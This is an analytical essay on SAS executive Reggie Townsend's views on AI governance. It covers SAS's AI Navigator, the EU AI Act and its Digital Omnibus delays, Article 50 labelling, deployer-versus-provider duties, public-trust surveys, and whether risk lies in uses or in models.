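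SAS has more at stake now that it sells AI Navigator, its software for tracking AI use cases. Bannier (2026) reports in *SAS tames AI chaos* that the company launched the product on 5 October 2026 and is offering customers six months free. Two partner firms, Protiviti and Asenion, supply packs of compliance guidelines, assessment questions and risk classifications, which will be worth more as governments pass more rules. When SAS announced the product in April, Townsend called AI governance "a growth driver". He said the biggest risk to a governance programme wasn't regulation but "a tool so complex that no one uses it". Townsend has a commercial interest in that view, since SAS is selling a simple tool, but it may well be true.

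His broader argument is that companies need trustworthy AI anyway, which would also answer the charge of self-interest. "If people won't trust it, they won't adopt it," he told Weldon. In a podcast with Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school, he discussed how customers trust a brand more, and buy more from it, when they think it uses AI ethically. If he is right, businesses would want model cards even if no government asked for them. Bannier cites supporting research from SAS, which found that organisations that followed trustworthy practices were 15 times more likely than others to say that their spending on AI had paid off well. But the research is SAS's own, and well-run companies may be better both at following such practices and at getting good returns from AI.

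Other SAS figures count against his argument. He told StationLM that 78% of organisations claim to trust AI fully, while only 40% have invested in making their systems demonstrably trustworthy. SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes banks racing towards a future in which AI makes important credit decisions by itself, even if they can't explain those decisions. So many organisations trust and adopt AI without the safeguards he recommends. In lending, adoption depends on the bank's trust, since an applicant's distrust won't stop the bank from using the model.

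### A global understanding

Townsend told StationLM in July 2026 that he had always been a fan of "if not a global standard, certainly a global understanding" on AI. He was due to discuss regulation in Japan the following month, and he wanted some consistency between the places where SAS does business. He said that part of his White House work had been to help build an international network for reaching such an understanding. He said that effort had "diminished a touch", and he hoped the United States would become "a more fervent contributor". He gave no other opinion of recent American policy in the interview.

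He didn't say what a global understanding would contain. Governments could reach one without adopting identical laws. They could agree on what a model card must record and still disagree about how low the ratio of approval rates can go before a bank has to act. SAS could then prepare a single document for all its markets, and small exporters would benefit even more. The danger is that governments would settle on whatever the least demanding of them would accept. Townsend probably sees consistency as desirable but not essential, since a year earlier he had compared differences between national rules to differences between plugs, which an adapter can solve.

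The current US dispute is over whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. Trump demanded a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order to that end in December. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a nationwide framework, according to WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation.

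Townsend doesn't appear to have taken a side. He mentioned New York and Colorado to StationLM only as places whose rules AI Navigator can check. His wish for a global understanding doesn't show which side he favors, because someone can want countries to cooperate and still want American states to be free to go further. SAS could benefit either way, since a single national law would be cheaper for it to follow, but fifty different ones would give its customers a better reason to buy AI Navigator.

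## The EU AI Act and judging risk by use

Townsend leans towards the EU AI Act's supporters because he thinks people who can foresee a harm have a responsibility to do something about it. In his July 2026 interview on the podcast Scouting for Growth, whose transcript StationLM published, he said he understands the detractors too. He is swayed by the Act's attempt to answer the questions he asks about every AI project: "for what purpose, to what end, for whom might it fail?" He said "welcome to life" about the harms that will surprise everyone.

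Townsend endorsed the Act's aim but didn't say whether its definitions or fines are right. His endorsement is hard to reconcile with his advice to let things settle before regulating, since the EU passed the Act in 2024, when very little had settled. The two views are consistent if foreseeable harms justify rules now and only rules for unforeseeable harms should wait, though he didn't make that distinction.

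### Labelling synthetic media

Townsend picked out Article 50, the provision on transparency. Companies have to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who uses AI at work to make a deepfake has to label it. Companies that supply AI tools for generating text, images, audio or video must also make sure the output carries marks that other software can detect. Townsend thought this seemed like a good idea, especially in wartime, when people need to know whether they are watching real missiles fall or an animation.

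His example depends more on the hidden marks than on the labels, because someone who fakes a missile strike to frighten people won't label the video. The generator's supplier must add the hidden mark, so it may be there even if the faker doesn't want it. A determined faker can remove it or use software from a company that ignores EU law, so the rule will probably work better against careless deception than against a government's propaganda. The rule might also make people trust unmarked footage too much.

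### The dates and the delay

The podcast's host, Sabine van der Linden, wrongly said the Act would become "fully enforceable" in December 2026. Townsend corrected part of this, saying that enforcement would still begin in August, the high-risk duties had moved to December 2027, and the Article 50 rules had moved to December 2026, though he wanted to check that last date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under it, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Townsend gave the first date correctly but did not mention the second.

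Townsend was mostly wrong about Article 50. The transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the extension to 2 December covers only the machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. A company that launched an image generator in September had to mark its output from launch. But the EU hadn't published the final text when Townsend spoke, and he said he needed to verify the date.

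He called the delay a "little reprieve" that reflected how long compliance takes, and told companies to keep preparing or get started. That is sensible advice, but the EU needed the time at least as much as companies did. According to the regulation, the delay resulted from late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Some politicians also presented the change as relief for business. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on it, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

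The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same system sold later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid for years the duties that apply to one launched a month later. Careful companies will use the extra sixteen months as Townsend suggests, but others have a reason to rush products to market before the duties start.

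### The AI Pact

SAS had promised to start early by signing the voluntary AI Pact. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024, and SAS publicised its signature that November. Townsend said on the podcast that SAS was "one of the first signers", which is fair if "first" includes companies that signed within the first couple of months.

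The pledge encourages companies to improve their AI governance, identify their high-risk systems and promote AI literacy. In the SAS (2024) announcement, Townsend said the company's "experience, culture and technology" had let it move quickly towards compliance. He didn't say there whether he thought the Act was a good law. SAS also said it was helping the Swedish Institute for Standards develop the technical standards for the Act, so it has had some influence on what compliance will mean.

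One of the pledges, on AI literacy, has since lost some of its legal backing. The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Under the Digital Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support it and needn't guarantee any particular level. The EU said the stricter duty was a heavy burden on smaller companies. This ought to be a difficult case for Townsend, who campaigns for AI literacy but also wants small companies to have room. He doesn't appear to have commented on it.

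### One model, three uses

Townsend mainly argues that value and risk "live" in use cases. He compared AI to the electricity in the podcast studio, where people cared only whether the lights were on. The host asked what he would tell a chief executive who said governance was handled because the company audited all its models. He replied, "show me your work." He said that auditing models was "necessary" but "insufficient", and that the company should start with an inventory of what it uses AI for.

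Suppose a bank in Rotterdam licenses one language model and puts it to three uses. The Act treats them very differently.

| Use | Place under the Act | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting marketing text | Not high-risk | The supplier marks generated text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market |
| Screening job applications | High-risk | The bank assigns trained people to oversee the system, monitors it, keeps its logs and tells applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |
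| Assessing a person's credit | High-risk | The same, and the bank must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

The last two are high-risk because employment and essential services, which include credit, are on the list of sensitive areas summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

An audit of the model alone would give the bank the same report for all three uses. Suppose the model tends to treat career gaps as a bad sign. That does no harm in advertising savings accounts, but in hiring it would count against many mothers. The bank would probably find the problem only by testing the model in that use, on job applications. Townsend is right about this, and it is the best argument for his approach.

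The approach still depends on a good list. The Act lists two of the uses Townsend likes to mention, lending and hiring, but not the third, sorting insurance claims. Its insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Yet a model that wrongly gives a claim low priority could leave a family whose house has burned down waiting months for money.

Use cases also multiply quickly. In ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation* (2025), Townsend described getting two requests from SAS employees within two hours, one to plan accounts with ChatGPT and the other to use the Chinese model DeepSeek for internal work. At that rate, he said, there would be 40 new use cases a month, counting only those management knew about. He had "zero desire" to know the details of them all. Nobody can closely examine 480 uses a year, so a company needs a quick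 way to find the few that matter, and the Act's categories are a reasonable first filter.

Townsend also cares what kind of technology a company picks for a use. He said on the podcast that high-risk jobs usually call for a deterministic system, which gives the same answer to the same input every time, and that a language model is probabilistic. By that test, the Rotterdam bank shouldn't let its language model decide on loans. But a deterministic system can still be unfair, because a fixed formula that marks down applicants from a formerly redlined ZIP code will do so every time.

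Townsend also wants people to stay in charge of such decisions. In its September 2026 release, SAS quoted him as saying that human oversight can't be "a ceremonial checkpoint at the end of an automated process". The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a recruiter who has to approve 500 rankings in a morning could easily approve them without checking them properly.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

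If the Rotterdam bank buys a finished system for screening applicants and follows the instructions, it is a deployer. Under Article 25 of the Act, it becomes the provider, with much heavier duties, if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

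A company could do the last of these without noticing. Suppose the bank licensed its language model as a writing assistant, and a human resources manager then starts using it to rank job applicants. The bank may now be the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and show that the system conforms to the Act before using it.

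Townsend said on the podcast that a customer who takes SAS's AI, does some things with it and sells the result becomes a provider. That is correct, but it could falsely reassure listeners, because the bank would become a provider even if it only used the result to rank its own applicants.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but must give the bank information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus added fines for suppliers that don't cooperate. This gives suppliers a reason to rule out as many uses as they can in their contracts. SAS promises its customers detailed technical documentation, including the limits of its tools, which is what a bank in this position would need most.

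### Whether public trust shows that the rules work

Townsend cited global surveys as evidence for the European approach. He said they show that people trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. He concluded that for anyone who likes effective governance, "the survey suggests that the EU is doing it best".

He didn't name a survey, but he almost certainly meant the one in Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). Across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, so he reported the ranking correctly. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

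His conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because the people Pew interviewed can't have been judging the Act's results. Pew interviewed people outside the United States from 8 January to 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The Act's first bans took effect in February that year, and its duties for high-risk systems still haven't started.

They seem to have been judging the EU itself. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, against 17% of those with an unfavourable view. About seven in ten Germans trusted it, but only about four in ten Italians did, although the same Act applies in both countries. People also trust their own governments slightly more than they trust the EU. A median of 55% trust their own country to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use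 of AI*.

Townsend also concluded, more modestly, that the EU's framework will become a reference point for customers and business partners. That is more plausible, because a supplier's compliance with a law people have heard of may reassure a buyer. To learn whether the rules work, researchers would have to compare a measure such as the rate of unfair rejections before and after December 2027.

### Whether the model is also a source of risk

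Along with his focus on uses, Townsend has long been impatient with talk of catastrophe. In his 2023 Senate statement, he wrote that "doomsday" predictions distract people from more immediate problems, and that there was "no evidence" for the end of humanity. But he added that it would be shortsighted to dismiss the concerns of so many experts, and that society should put resources into extreme threats "based on how probable they are".

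The Kenan Institute's *Dean’s Speaker Series* reported that Townsend, speaking at a university, expected neither a society in which people sit on the beach and write poems nor one in which they are "subservient to droids". In the 2026 interview, he similarly said he wanted public knowledge of AI to rest on neither doom nor utopia.

Townsend's rule for allocating resources leaves out the size of the harm. The NIST framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to a thousand expected deaths, so it would deserve a lot of attention despite being unlikely. Townsend may well have taken this for granted, but his rule as worded would give such threats few resources.

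The Act he leans towards doesn't judge risk by use alone either. It has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, however customers use the models, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets them out. All these developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, however it is used. Townsend doesn't appear to have said what he thinks of these duties, which fall mainly on companies that build large models.

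A cyberattack is a use like any other, but governing by use relies on the user's cooperation. A bank will list its use cases because it wants to obey the law. Criminals have no such motive, so only the organisations that train the model, test it and decide who gets it can act before a criminal does.

The Act's duties don't refute Townsend's remark about the end of humanity, because they aren't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. They also fit his qualification fairly well, since only the developers of the most advanced models have to plan for extreme threats, while the rules on hiring and credit deal with present harms. The duties do count against the idea that governing uses is enough by itself, though Townsend doesn't quite hold that view, as he called auditing models necessary.

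He has also accepted some safeguards in the model itself. In the interview, he remarked without complaint that new models flag certain questions about biology. In a comment that CXO Insight Middle East published, he predicted that AI safety institutes would help bring consistency across borders, and testing models is a large part of those institutes' work. He also added to his electricity comparison that if the people in the studio had been engineers at the local power company, they would probably have cared about the big transformers.

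Townsend's advice to ordinary companies still holds. A model can pass every safety test and still reject mothers with gaps in their careers, and a developer in California won't find that out for a bank in Rotterdam. But the bank has no practical way to test whether its writing assistant could hack into a power station.
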